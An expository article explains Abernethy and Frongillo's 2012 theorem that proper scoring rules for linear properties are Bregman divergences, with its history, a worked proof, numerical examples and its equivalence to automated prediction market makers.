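# Abernethy and Frongillo's characterization of scoring rules for linear properties

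## Scoring rules and what was known before 2012

In *A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2012) determined which scoring rules reward a forecaster for honestly reporting the expected value of a vector of quantities. Under a weak smoothness condition, every such rule is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance defined by a convex function, apart from a term that the forecaster's report cannot change.

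A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasters, economists use them to set payments, and machine learning researchers, who call them loss functions, use them to measure the error of a model's predictions.

### Why the choice of rule matters

In the doctoral dissertation *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents*, Frongillo (2013) imagines a supervisor of weather stations who ties part of her forecasters' pay to accuracy. If a forecaster reports probability p of rain, the supervisor pays $50·p that day if it rains and $50·(1 − p) if it stays dry. Forecasters earn more by assigning more probability to what happens, but they can raise their expected pay by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 20% likely. Reporting 0.2 earns $10 if it rains and $40 if it stays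 dry, for an expected payment of 0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $40 = $34. Reporting 0 earns nothing if it rains and $50 if it stays dry, for an expected payment of $40. The same calculation leads every forecaster to report 0 or 1, whichever is closer to their true belief.

The supervisor also wants to know how many inches will fall, and pays a $30 bonus for a figure within 0.1 inches of the measured amount, which rewards forecasters for reporting the single most likely amount. A forecaster who thinks rain is likely but has little idea how much will fall may then do best by forecasting a 100% chance of rain and zero inches. The supervisor switches to a bonus for small relative error, which favors much higher figures, and stations start to forecast a 0% chance of rain and almost two inches. The story is invented, but Frongillo notes that forecasters' employers and evaluators have used all of these formulas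 in practice.

Squaring the errors fixes both problems. If the supervisor deducts $50 times the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the forecaster with the 20% belief loses $8 on average by reporting 0.2 and $10 by reporting 0. Likewise, a squared penalty on the forecast of inches is smallest on average when the forecaster reports the mean of their belief.

### Definitions

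Ω is the set of possible outcomes, and ω is the one that occurs. The forecaster holds a belief p, a probability distribution over Ω, and announces a report r. A loss ℓ(r, ω) is a number that depends on the report and the outcome, and the forecaster wants it to be small. A score is a loss with its sign reversed, so the payments above are scores. From here on, the text uses losses.

A property Γ assigns to each distribution p the value Γ(p) that an honest forecaster should report. A loss is *proper* for Γ if, for every p, reporting Γ(p) minimizes the expected loss under p. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well, and it then *elicits* Γ. A property is *elicitable* if some loss elicits it.

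Where only rain or no rain can happen, a forecaster can easily report the whole distribution. For next month's gas price, an example from the talk that Frongillo (2012), in *A Characterization of Scoring Rules for Linear Properties*, gave on the result, the outcomes are infinitely many, and it makes more sense to request a summary. The theorem concerns summaries of the form

Γ(p) = E_p[φ(ω)],

where φ maps each outcome to a vector and E_p is the expectation under p. These are the *linear properties*: if p is a mixture of two distributions, Γ(p) is the same mixture of their two values. With φ(ω) = ω the property is the mean. With φ(ω) = (ω, ω², …, ωᵏ) it is the first k moments. If φ(ω) is the vector with a 1 in the place of ω and 0 everywhere else, written 1_ω, the expectation is the full list of probabilities, so reporting an entire distribution over finitely many outcomes is a special case.

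Variance is not a linear property. A quantity that is certainly 0 has variance 0, as does one that is certainly 1, but an even mixture of the two has variance 1/4. A forecaster can still convey a variance through linear properties by reporting the first two moments, m₁ and m₂, from which the recipient can compute m₂ − m₁². A function that converts one reported value into another in this way is called a *link function*.

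A function f is *convex* if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, that is, if f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y) for all x and y and every t between 0 and 1. It is strictly convex if equality holds only when x = y or t is 0 or 1. A tangent to a convex function never goes above its graph. At a kink, such as |x| has at zero, many lines touch the graph without going above it, and the slope of each is a *subgradient*.

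The *Bregman divergence* of a convex f is

D_f(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − ∇f(y)·(x − y).

In one dimension, the divergence is the vertical gap at x between the graph of the convex function f and its tangent line at y. For f(x) = x² and y = 1, the tangent line is 2x − 1. At x = 3, the graph is at 9 and the line is at 5, so the divergence is 4, or (3 − 1)². In general, this f gives the squared distance (x − y)².

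Other convex functions give other distances. The function f(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) gives the logarithmic loss, which is −log r when an event with forecast probability r occurs. Squared and logarithmic loss are both strictly proper for that probability, but they penalize confident mistakes very differently. If the event occurs after a report of 0.1, the squared loss is 0.81 and the logarithmic loss is about 2.3. After a report of 0.001, the squared loss rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic loss rises to about 6.9. Frongillo gives this contrast as a reason to want a characterization. Someone with a particular notion of error in mind needs to know whether a proper loss can match it.

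### From Brier to Savage

The literature usually starts with Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier complained that verification schemes encouraged "hedging", because forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyze the weather. He proposed adding up, over all the classes of weather, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if that class occurred, 0 if it didn't), then averaging over occasions. Scores range from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones.

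Brier tried his score on ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who knew only the overall frequency and gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. A constant forecast of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and a constant forecast of 0 would have scored 0.6. Among constant forecasts, the observed frequencies always score best, which is properness with frequencies in place of beliefs. Brier did not ask which other formulas had this property. I. J. Good added the logarithmic score in 1952.

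John McCarthy introduced convexity to the subject in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as one of paying a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities and carries out the experiments his employer would want. Let f(p) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. McCarthy observed, in a remark Frongillo quotes, that f must be convex because a free experiment is always worth looking at. Suppose the experiment will move the forecaster's belief to p with probability t and to p* otherwise. Without looking, the forecaster expects a score of f(tp + (1 − t)p*). If the forecaster plans to look, the expected score is t·f(p) + (1 − t)·f(p*). Convexity means that the second score is never smaller than the first. Under squared loss, a forecaster at 50% expects to lose 0.25. If a free radar reading will move the belief to 20%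 or 80% with equal chances, the expected loss drops to 0.16.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, a 2025 survey, credits McCarthy with a general characterization for finite sets of outcomes, though McCarthy's paper had a flaw. By his account, a reader found an error in the case of two possible weather outcomes, but McCarthy had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was at issue.

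In 1971, the statistician Leonard Savage published the treatment that most later work builds on. In one of his arguments, a seller offers a little of a commodity at each price α, starting from zero, and the buyer names the price r at which they will stop buying. A buyer who values the commodity at p gains p − α on each unit, so they profit from purchases below p, lose money on purchases above it, and do best by stopping at r = p. If the seller offers λ(α) units at price α, the buyer's total gain is the integral of λ(α)(p − α) from 0 to r, and naming their true value p remains optimal for any positive λ.

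The other form of the idea is the *Savage representation*. Written as a loss for a forecaster who reports a whole distribution r, it is

ℓ(r, ω) = −f(r) − ∇f(r)·(1_ω − r),

with f strictly convex. Apart from the minus signs, this is the height of a tangent plane: draw the plane that touches f at r, and read it off at the point 1_ω. To see why the loss is strictly proper, take expectations. The average of 1_ω under p is p itself, so the expected loss is minus the height at p of the plane drawn at r. No tangent plane rises above f, and the plane drawn at p reaches it there. Reporting r = p therefore gives the smallest possible loss, −f(p), and strict convexity rules out ties.

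With two outcomes a single number is enough, so let r be the reported probability of rain and let ω be 1 or 0. Choose f(p) = p². The formula becomes

ℓ(r, ω) = −r² − 2r(ω − r) = r² − 2rω = (r − ω)² − ω².

The last term does not depend on the report, and what remains is squared loss. For any f, adding f(1_ω) to Savage's loss likewise turns it into the Bregman divergence D_f(1_ω, r). Two losses give identical incentives if they differ only by a term that does not depend on the report, an equivalence that McCarthy had already introduced. In the trading argument, when λ is the second derivative of f, the buyer's gain is the height of the tangent line, again up to a term that does not depend on r. For f(p) = p², the seller offers two units at every price.

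Savage then treated expectations. If φ(ω) replaces 1_ω and r is a reported mean, the same tangent argument shows that every loss of this form is proper for E_p[φ(ω)]. Savage also argued for the converse, that no other losses are proper, which is the harder claim. His argument was more explicit than McCarthy's but, in Frongillo's judgment, still not completely rigorous.

### What the later results covered

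Kent Osband (1985) supplied a rigorous version for expected values, including expected values of functions of the underlying variable. Arindam Banerjee, Xin Guo and Hui Wang (2005) approached the question from machine learning, where the mean was known to minimize the average Bregman divergence to a set of data, just as it minimizes the average squared error. They gave conditions under which Bregman divergences are the only losses that the mean minimizes in this way. Frongillo points out that their setting allows the loss to depend only on the value of the variable, φ(ω), and not on the outcome ω behind it. Suppose a station records both rainfall and temperature, and the forecaster reports only mean rainfall. A loss could also use the temperature reading, and a full characterization has to determine what form such a loss can take. Nearly all the work on expected values also assumed some differentiability,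 and in 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting called for a result that would unify and strengthen it.

More was known about scoring rules for reports of entire distributions. Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007) showed that a generalized Savage form is necessary and sufficient for such a rule to be proper, even for probability measures on arbitrary spaces.

Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham (2008) studied properties that are single numbers but need not be linear. In their characterization, the score is an integral of λ(α)·v(α, ω) over α, up to the reported value. The designer chooses the nonnegative weight λ, and the property alone determines v. For the mean, v is ω − α, and the integral is the total profit from Savage's sequence of purchases.

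They extended this to vectors only under very restrictive conditions. For linear properties, the extension does not cover quadratic losses that mix coordinates. For example, the convex function f(r) = r₁² + r₂² + r₁r₂ gives the divergence d₁² + d₂² + d₁d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the two coordinates. Overshooting both coordinates by one unit gives a loss of 3, while overshooting one and undershooting the other by one unit gives a loss of 1. This loss elicits a pair of means, but the cross term prevents it from being *separable*, meaning a sum of one loss for each coordinate.

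In a table in his 2012 slides, Frongillo sorted the known characterizations by the dimension of the report and the kind of property. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham had characterized the one-dimensional case. Gneiting and Raftery, along with Elodie Vernet, Mark Reid and Robert Williamson (2011), had covered the case where the report is the distribution itself. Nonlinear properties of higher dimension were open. The talk addressed the remaining case, linear properties of dimension above one. The table omits partial results on this case by Osband and by Banerjee's group, whose assumptions kept them from a full characterization.

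Gneiting and Raftery's theorem comes close to the 2012 result but also falls short of it. Any proper loss for a summary gives a proper loss for whole distributions, since one can compute the summary of the reported distribution and apply the loss to that. Their theorem then gives a convex function on the space of distributions, whereas the 2012 result requires one on the much smaller space of reports. For example, under squared loss for a mean, an honest forecaster's expected loss is the variance, which can differ between distributions with the same mean. It becomes a function of the mean alone only after ω², the squared outcome, is subtracted from the loss.

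## The 2012 theorem and its proof

For a linear property Γ(p) = E_p[φ(ω)], the convex function can take the reports themselves as its input. Abernethy and Frongillo proved that, under a weak differentiability condition, a loss ℓ is proper for Γ exactly when

ℓ(r, ω) = D_f(φ(ω), r) + g(ω)

for some convex function f on the space of reports and some function g of the outcome alone. The loss is strictly proper exactly when f is strictly convex. In his slides, Frongillo describes the differentiability assumptions as "extremely weak" and leaves out g, which appears in the version he gives in his dissertation. That version covers reports in the interior of the set of values Γ can take, because the boundary allows exceptions.

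Writing out the divergence and merging f(φ(ω)) with g(ω) gives the equivalent form

ℓ(r, ω) = −f(r) − ∇f(r)·(φ(ω) − r) + h(ω).

The last term adds the same amount, E_p[h(ω)], to the expected loss of every report. A supervisor can use it to set the general level of pay but not to influence the forecast.

At the station that records both rainfall and temperature, where the supervisor asks only for mean rainfall, this form lets temperature enter the loss only through h. Suppose the supervisor instead triples the squared error on cold days. A forecaster expects, with equal chances, a warm day with one inch of rain or a cold day with none. The forecaster's mean is 0.5 inches, but the report that minimizes the expected loss, ½(r − 1)² + ½·3r², is 0.25 inches.

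### Why these losses are proper

Savage's tangent argument already gives this direction of the theorem. Written out in terms of the divergence, as Frongillo does in the slides, it also shows what a wrong report costs. Take the expectation of the divergence under the belief p:

E_p[D_f(φ(ω), r)] = E_p[f(φ(ω))] − f(r) − ∇f(r)·(E_p[φ(ω)] − r).

The outcome enters the last term only through φ(ω), and it enters linearly, so the expectation passes inside and turns φ(ω) into Γ(p). Now add and subtract f(Γ(p)):

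E_p[D_f(φ(ω), r)] = E_p[f(φ(ω))] − f(Γ(p)) + D_f(Γ(p), r).

The report r appears only in D_f(Γ(p), r). This term reaches its minimum of zero when r = Γ(p), and only then if f is strictly convex. The other two terms are the loss that even an honest forecaster expects.

A wrong report therefore raises the expected loss by D_f(Γ(p), r), so a proper loss for a mean can match a measure of error only if that measure has the form D_f. The supervisor in Frongillo's story wanted small relative errors in the rainfall forecasts, but the bonus she chose distorted the forecasts. She could have used f(r) = −log r. If the forecaster's mean is m, reporting r then adds m/r − log(m/r) − 1 to the expected loss, which depends only on the ratio of m to r. Reporting half the mean adds 0.307 and reporting double adds 0.193, whether the mean is a tenth of an inch or ten inches. On a dry day φ(ω) = 0 and the divergence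 is infinite, but with h = 0 the loss is log r + φ(ω)/r − 1, which is finite for any positive report.

She could not have made the extra cost equal to the absolute error |m − r|, because the kink in |m − r| moves with r. For a fixed r, a Bregman divergence is f minus a straight line, so any kinks it has are the kinks of f and stay in the same place for every r.

### The quadratic family and a two-moment example

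Suppose the extra cost should depend only on the error Γ(p) − r, and not on where in the report space the error occurs. For a fixed r, the second derivatives of D_f(x, r) in x are those of f at x. If shifting x and r together leaves the divergence unchanged, those second derivatives must be the same everywhere, and f must be quadratic. The losses that result are

ℓ(r, ω) = (φ(ω) − r)ᵀC(φ(ω) − r),

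where C is a symmetric matrix that is positive-definite, meaning that vᵀCv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, cite Lemma 7 of the 2012 paper for the strict properness of this family. The convex function behind it is f(r) = rᵀCr.

For example, suppose the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the forecaster reports the first two moments, so that φ(ω) = (ω, ω²). The honest report is Γ(p) = (0.75, 1.25). With C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and errors d₁ and d₂ in the two coordinates, the loss is 2d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + d₂². The table compares the honest report with the report (1, 1).

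| Outcome | Probability | φ(ω) | Loss of (0.75, 1.25) | Loss of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 4.5625 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | (1, 1) | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | (2, 4) | 17.5625 | 17 |
| Average | | | 6.6875 | 6.75 |

The report (1, 1) does better than the honest report if the outcome is 1 or 2, but on average it does worse by 0.0625. The divergence gives the same figure, since the difference between Γ(p) and (1, 1) is (−0.25, 0.25) and 2(0.0625) − 2(0.0625) + 0.0625 = 0.0625. The honest report's expected loss also agrees with the formula, since E_p[f(φ(ω))] − f(Γ(p)) = 11.25 − 4.5625 = 6.6875.

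The penalty for reporting (1, 1) is small, even though the report implies a variance of 1 − 1² = 0, as if the outcome were certain, while the true variance is 1.25 − 0.75² = 0.6875. The report (0.5, 1) has errors of the same size in each coordinate and implies a much closer variance of 0.75, yet its loss is 0.3125 higher than that of the honest report. Changing the off-diagonal entries of C from 1 to −1 gives another strictly proper loss and swaps the two penalties. All strictly proper losses for a property agree on the best report, but they can rank imperfect reports differently. Hu and Kash start from this kind of disagreement, which matters when a statistical model is too simple to produce the best report.

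### Why there are no other proper losses

The converse requires finding f for an arbitrary proper loss. In the slides, Frongillo takes his intuition from the case where the forecaster reports the entire distribution. Let L(r; p) be the expected loss of report r under belief p, and let f(p) = −L(p; p), which is minus the expected loss of an honest forecaster. For a fixed report r, the function −L(r; q) is linear in the belief q, so its graph is a plane. The plane meets f at q = r and never goes above f, because under a proper loss no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. A function with such a plane at every point is convex. The loss ℓ(r, ω) is minus the height of the plane at the point 1_ω, which is Savage's formula. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, a 2024 paper, uses the same function, which it calls the negative Bayes risk, as the generator of the Bregman divergence.

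When the report r is a summary of the distribution, such as a vector of moments, L(r; r) no longer makes sense, because r is not itself a distribution and many distributions may share it. Frongillo therefore chooses one distribution p̂(r) for each report r, with Γ(p̂(r)) = r, and defines f(r) as minus the expected loss of r under p̂(r).

The choice of p̂ matters. Take squared loss for the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. If p̂(r) puts all its probability on r, the expected loss is always zero, so f is zero everywhere and the formula does not return squared loss. If p̂(r) instead puts probability r on 1 and the rest on 0, the expected loss is r(1 − r), so f(r) = r² − r. This f is strictly convex, and the formula returns squared loss up to a term that depends only on the outcome. The results differ because squared loss contains ω². Its expectation is r² under the point mass, which exactly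 cancels the convexity, but only r under the mixture, and a linear term leaves f strictly convex.

Frongillo's dissertation gives the general argument. It shows that if two distributions have the same value of Γ, their expected losses differ by an amount that does not depend on the report. Subtracting the part of the loss that depends only on the outcome then ensures that every choice of p̂ gives the same f.

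This step also uses smoothness. Assume there are finitely many outcomes, and let p and q be two distributions with Γ(p) = Γ(q). Their difference d = p − q assigns each outcome ω a number d(ω). These numbers sum to zero, and so do the vectors d(ω)φ(ω), so adding a small multiple of d to a distribution moves probability between outcomes without changing Γ.

Let r be any report in the interior of the set of possible values, and let p′ be a distribution with Γ(p′) = r that gives every outcome positive probability. For small δ, p′ + δd is also a distribution with value r. Because the loss is proper, r minimizes the expected loss under both p′ and p′ + δd. If those expected losses are differentiable at r, both gradients are zero there. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the gradients differ by δ times the gradient of L(r; p) − L(r; q), which must therefore also be zero. Since r could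 be any interior report, L(r; p) − L(r; q) is constant.

The argument requires gradients only at honest reports, and in his dissertation Frongillo derives the required flatness from properness alone. The argument does require Γ to be linear, because for a nonlinear property, adding some of d to p′ could change the honest report, and r would then no longer minimize both expected losses.

Adding a fourth outcome to the two-moment example shows the constant difference. With only the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, the first two moments determine the distribution. If 3 is also possible, the probabilities 0.45, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 give the same moments, 0.75 and 1.25, as the original 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Under the new distribution, the honest report has an average loss of 9.0875 and the report (1, 1) has an average loss of 9.15. Both figures are 2.4 higher than under the original distribution, so the penalty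 for misreporting is still 0.0625.

To finish the proof, fix a reference report r₀ and let K(r; p) = L(r; p) − L(r₀; p). This subtracts from the loss a term that depends only on the outcome, namely ℓ(r₀, ω). Two distributions with the same Γ now have the same K, because the constant cancels. Since K is also linear in p, it must have the form

K(r; p) = a(r) + b(r)·Γ(p),

where a(r) is a number and b(r) a vector. Define f(r) = −K(r; p̂(r)), using any p̂. This is the amount that a forecaster whose honest report is r saves by giving it instead of r₀. If the honest report is s, properness means that s costs no more than r:

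−f(s) ≤ a(r) + b(r)·s = −f(r) + b(r)·(s − r).

Reversing the signs gives f(s) ≥ f(r) − b(r)·(s − r) for every r and s. At each r, then, a plane of slope −b(r) touches f and nowhere goes above it. That makes f convex and −b(r) a subgradient, or the gradient ∇f(r) where f has one. Substituting for a and b gives

K(r; p) = −f(r) − ∇f(r)·(Γ(p) − r).

If p puts all its probability on one outcome ω, then Γ(p) = φ(ω) and K(r; p) = ℓ(r, ω) − ℓ(r₀, ω). This gives the form in the theorem, with h(ω) = ℓ(r₀, ω). In the example with r₀ = (1, 1), this f is (r − r₀)ᵀC(r − r₀). It differs from rᵀCr only by a linear function and a constant, so the two have the same Bregman divergence.

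Frongillo points out that the result extends to some nonlinear properties through an invertible link function. For example, a supervisor who wants reports of a mean m and a variance v can convert each report to the moments (m, v + m²) and apply any loss from the theorem. Under the same conditions, every proper loss for the mean and variance can be constructed this way.

### Comparison with Savage

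Taking φ(ω) = 1_ω makes Γ(p) equal to p and recovers Savage's formula. Each report then corresponds to only one distribution, so p̂ involves no choice and the step about distributions with the same Γ is trivial. The extra term h(ω) is also redundant. Subtracting the linear function Σ h(ω)r(ω) from f changes the tangent-plane formula by exactly h(ω), so a different convex function can absorb any h. When the report is a shorter summary of the distribution, f can absorb only terms of the form c + v·φ(ω), for a number c and a vector v. For instance, if the report is mean rainfall, a bonus for cold days has to stay outside f.

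When the forecaster reports a whole distribution instead of a linear property, the extra expected loss from a wrong report is still a Bregman divergence. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, a 2019 paper, restates this classical result. If the truth is p and the forecaster reports q, the extra expected loss under logarithmic loss is the relative entropy, the sum of p(ω) log(p(ω)/q(ω)) over the outcomes. Under quadratic loss, it is half the squared distance between p and q.

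The tangent-plane form was not new in 2012, since Savage had already used it for expectations. Sources disagree about who first connected it to Bregman divergences. *Calibeating for general proper losses*, a 2026 paper, credits the explicit connection to Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid in 2004, Andreas Buja and colleagues, and Gneiting and Raftery in 2007. Frongillo traces it to Savage, who in 1971 studied a function that is a Bregman divergence in his setting. Frongillo describes the equivalence between scoring rules and divergences in his own work as "far from groundbreaking" and says its value lies in its generality.

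The 2012 theorem is more general than earlier results mostly in its converse. It establishes necessity for vector reports and for losses that may depend on everything about the outcome and need not be separable.

Cross terms change Savage's picture of a buyer who accepts units until the price reaches their value. In one dimension, the expected loss changes with the report r at the rate λ(r)(r − m), where m is the true mean and λ = f″ is the number of units on offer at price r. For vectors, Frongillo shows that when f is twice differentiable, the gradient of the expected loss is the matrix of second derivatives of f at r, multiplied by r − Γ(p). In the two-moment example this matrix is 2C = [[4, 2], [2, 2]]. At the report (1, 1), the error r − Γ(p) is (0.25, −0.25) and the gradient is (0.5, 0). The forecaster gains by lowering the reported first moment, but has no incentive to correct the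 second alone, because with the first held at 1, the best second moment to report is 1, even though the true value is 1.25. Under a separable loss, the best report for each coordinate is its true value, whatever the forecaster reports for the other.

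## The equivalence with prediction markets

In Savage's argument, a buyer reveals what a commodity is worth to them by trading with a seller whose prices follow a fixed schedule. An automated market maker acts as the seller for many traders in turn, each starting from the price where the last one stopped. The 2012 paper's second result is what Abernethy and Frongillo call a "strong equivalence" between these market makers and scoring rules for linear properties. Every proper loss for an expected value has a matching market, in which a trader's profit equals the drop in the loss.

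### Market scoring rules and cost functions

A prediction market trades contracts that pay, for example, $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes that rain is 30% likely expects to profit by buying below $0.30 or selling above it, so the price reflects the traders' beliefs. But trading can stop if traders deal only with each other. Frongillo notes that if one trader has real information and the others know they have none, nobody trades and the price is meaningless.

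In 2003, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a market maker who posts a forecast r₀ and a proper loss ℓ. Any trader may change the current forecast r to a new one r′. Once the outcome ω is known, the trader receives ℓ(r, ω) − ℓ(r′, ω), or pays if this is negative. The trader cannot influence the first term, so the best r′ is the honest report, which minimizes expected loss. Hanson called this a *market scoring rule*.

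Suppose a market uses squared loss, measured in dollars, and its forecast of rain starts at 0.5. One trader raises it to 0.7, and a second raises it to 0.9. If it rains, the first receives 0.25 − 0.09 = $0.16 and the second receives 0.09 − 0.01 = $0.08. The intermediate loss of 0.09 cancels, so the market maker pays for the total improvement, 0.25 − 0.01 = $0.24. The market maker's total payment cannot exceed $0.25, however many people trade.

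In 2007, Yiling Chen and David Pennock developed a version that looks more like an ordinary market in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. The market maker sells one contract for each possible outcome, which pays $1 if that outcome occurs. A vector q records how many of each contract the market maker has sold, and a bundle s costs C(q + s) − C(q), where C is a convex *cost function*. The price of a very small purchase is the gradient ∇C(q), and because C is convex, buying a contract never lowers its price.

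For logarithmic loss, Hanson had already worked out the prices: the contract on outcome i costs rᵢ = e^qᵢ / (e^q₁ + … + e^qₙ). Chen and Pennock showed that the cost function C(q) = log(e^q₁ + … + e^qₙ) produces these prices, so that log rᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). If a trader buys the bundle s and outcome i occurs, the profit is

sᵢ − C(q + s) + C(q) = log r′ᵢ − log rᵢ,

which is the drop in logarithmic loss. Chen and Pennock translated some other classes of scoring rules into cost functions but found that the direct conversion was not always easy. Chen and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan then established a much broader equivalence, in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), for markets that have a contract for every outcome.

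### Selling only a few contracts

Ten teams can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, far too many to sell a contract on each. Abernethy, Chen and Wortman Vaughan addressed this problem in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010). Their market maker might sell 45 contracts, one for each pair of teams, each paying $1 if the first team in the pair finishes above the second. In general, φ(ω) lists what each contract pays under outcome ω, and a bundle s pays s·φ(ω). A trader with belief p values the contracts at E_p[φ(ω)], so the prices are a forecast of a linear property.

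Some prices would give traders a sure profit. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" can be true. If a contract paying $1 when its statement is true cost $0.90 for each of the three, a trader could sell one of each for $2.70 and pay out at most $2. To prevent this, the market maker keeps the price vector within the set of all weighted averages of the payoff vectors φ(ω), which is also the set of values the linear property can take.

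The cost function that does this comes from a strictly convex function f on that set:

C(q) = max over x of [q·x − f(x)].

This C is the *convex conjugate* of f (with a supremum in place of the maximum if no x attains it). The x that attains the maximum is the price vector. For any q′, since C(q′) is a maximum, it is at least q′·x − f(x), which equals C(q) + x·(q′ − q). A plane of slope x therefore touches C at q and never goes above it, so the price vector ∇C(q) is x. The prices stay in the permitted set because the maximum is taken over that set. If x is in the set's interior and f is smooth there, the maximum also requires q = ∇f(x). The gradient of f then converts prices into quantities sold, and the gradient of C converts quantities back into prices.

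For a single contract on rain, take f(x) = x² on [0, 1]. The expression qx − x² is largest at x = q/2, so for q between 0 and 2 the price is q/2 and C(q) = q²/4. To move the price from 0.4 to 0.6, a trader raises q from 0.8 to 1.2, buying 0.4 contracts for 0.36 − 0.16 = $0.20. Savage's seller would supply the same quantity, since for this f the seller offers two contracts per unit of price, and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

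| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of 0.4 contracts | $0.40 | $0 |
| Cost | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Profit | $0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Squared loss at 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Squared loss at 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Drop in squared loss | 0.20 | −0.20 |

A trader who believes that rain is 60% likely expects to make 0.6 × $0.20 − 0.4 × $0.20 = $0.04, which is (0.6 − 0.4)², the divergence between the belief and the old price. A trader who believes 50% would only break even on this trade. They do better if they stop when the price reaches 0.5, having bought 0.2 contracts for $0.09, with an expected profit of $0.01.

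### Why profits and proper losses match

The match in the table holds for any smooth f. Suppose a trade changes the quantities from q to q′ and the prices from r to r′. Because r attains the maximum that defines C(q), C(q) = q·r − f(r), and likewise for q′ and r′. Substituting these into the trader's profit gives

(q′ − q)·φ(ω) − C(q′) + C(q) = [f(r′) + q′·(φ(ω) − r′)] − [f(r) + q·(φ(ω) − r)].

With q = ∇f(r) and q′ = ∇f(r′), each bracket is the height at φ(ω) of a tangent plane to f. The profit is therefore D_f(φ(ω), r) − D_f(φ(ω), r′), the decrease in Bregman divergence when r changes to r′.

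The tangent-plane heights at the outcomes are also the market maker's losses, with gains counted as negative losses. At a price of 0.6 in the rain market, the market maker has sold 1.2 contracts since q = 0 and collected $0.36, so they will lose $0.84 if it rains and gain $0.36 if it does not. The tangent to x² at 0.6 has height 0.84 at 1 and −0.36 at 0. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) uses this fact to convert prices into a market maker's liabilities.

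Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, derived the profit formula and proved a converse: if a market of this kind pays traders the drop in some loss, that loss is a Bregman divergence plus a term that depends only on the outcome. They also showed that every such loss has a market, under technical conditions on f and the range of prices. In his 2012 talk, Frongillo combined this result with the characterization theorem:

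1. Traders' profits are the drop in a loss exactly when the loss is a Bregman divergence.
2. A loss is a Bregman divergence exactly when it is proper for a linear property.
3. Automated market makers and proper losses for means therefore correspond one to one.

The second step needs the hard direction of the 2012 theorem. Without it, there might be proper losses for a mean that no market maker selling shares could reproduce. The correspondence holds up to differences that don't affect trading. A term in the loss that depends only on the outcome cancels because a trader receives the difference of two losses, and adding a linear function to f only changes the starting count of shares.

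The 2011 paper was about machine learning competitions. Netflix had offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its predictions of users' film ratings. This gave competitors a reason to hide their methods and paid nothing for a 9.9% improvement. Abernethy and Frongillo proposed posting a current model that anyone could modify, and paying each participant according to how much their change reduced the loss on test data.

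This arrangement can also protect the operator against bad forecasts. In one of their examples, a firm pays $1 per bit to store characters from an unfamiliar source and bases its code on crowdsourced probabilities. If it pays participants the full drop in its storage cost and charges them for any increase, its total expected cost does not depend on their final forecast. With eight possible characters and a uniform starting forecast, the firm expects to pay $3 per character whatever the participants do (ignoring rounding in the code lengths).

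The mechanism works for losses that are not Bregman divergences, but a trader who has bet on a change to the model may then be unable to undo the bet once other people have changed the model again. In a share market, traders can sell their shares back at any time before the outcome is known. Abernethy and Frongillo give linear regression as an example where no share market can implement the loss. With a single input x and target y, the slope that minimizes the expected squared error is E[xy]/E[x²], a ratio of expectations and not itself an expectation.

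### Kinks and exponential families

In chapter 4 of his dissertation, Frongillo extends the equivalence to convex functions that need not be differentiable everywhere. Almost without conditions, a market can offer the same payoffs as a loss in Savage's form, because each report r corresponds to the quantities given by a subgradient of f at r. But a scoring rule may not be able to match a market's payoffs if f has a kink. For f(r) = |r| + r²/2, every q between −1 and 1 gives the price 0 and has C(q) = 0. A trader can go from q = 0 to q = ½ for free and receive half of φ(ω), which may be positive or negative, without moving the price. No scoring rule can match this trade, since the report has not changed.

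A similar problem arises at the edge of the price range. In the rain market, the price stays at $1 once q reaches 2. A trader who then buys another contract pays $1 and loses it if the day is dry, but the forecast and its squared loss stay the same. Frongillo's equivalence therefore covers only interior prices.

The dissertation adds a fourth object, the *exponential family*, to losses, markets and divergences. An exponential family is a set of distributions of the form p_θ(ω) = exp(θ·φ(ω) − Ψ(θ)), where Ψ(θ) makes the total probability 1. The normal distributions are one such family, with φ(ω) = (ω, ω²). Each member has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same expected φ(ω). Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid generalized these families in 2004 by using other measures of entropy. In Frongillo's version, the member with mean r minimizes a chosen convex function F among all distributions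 p with Γ(p) = r.

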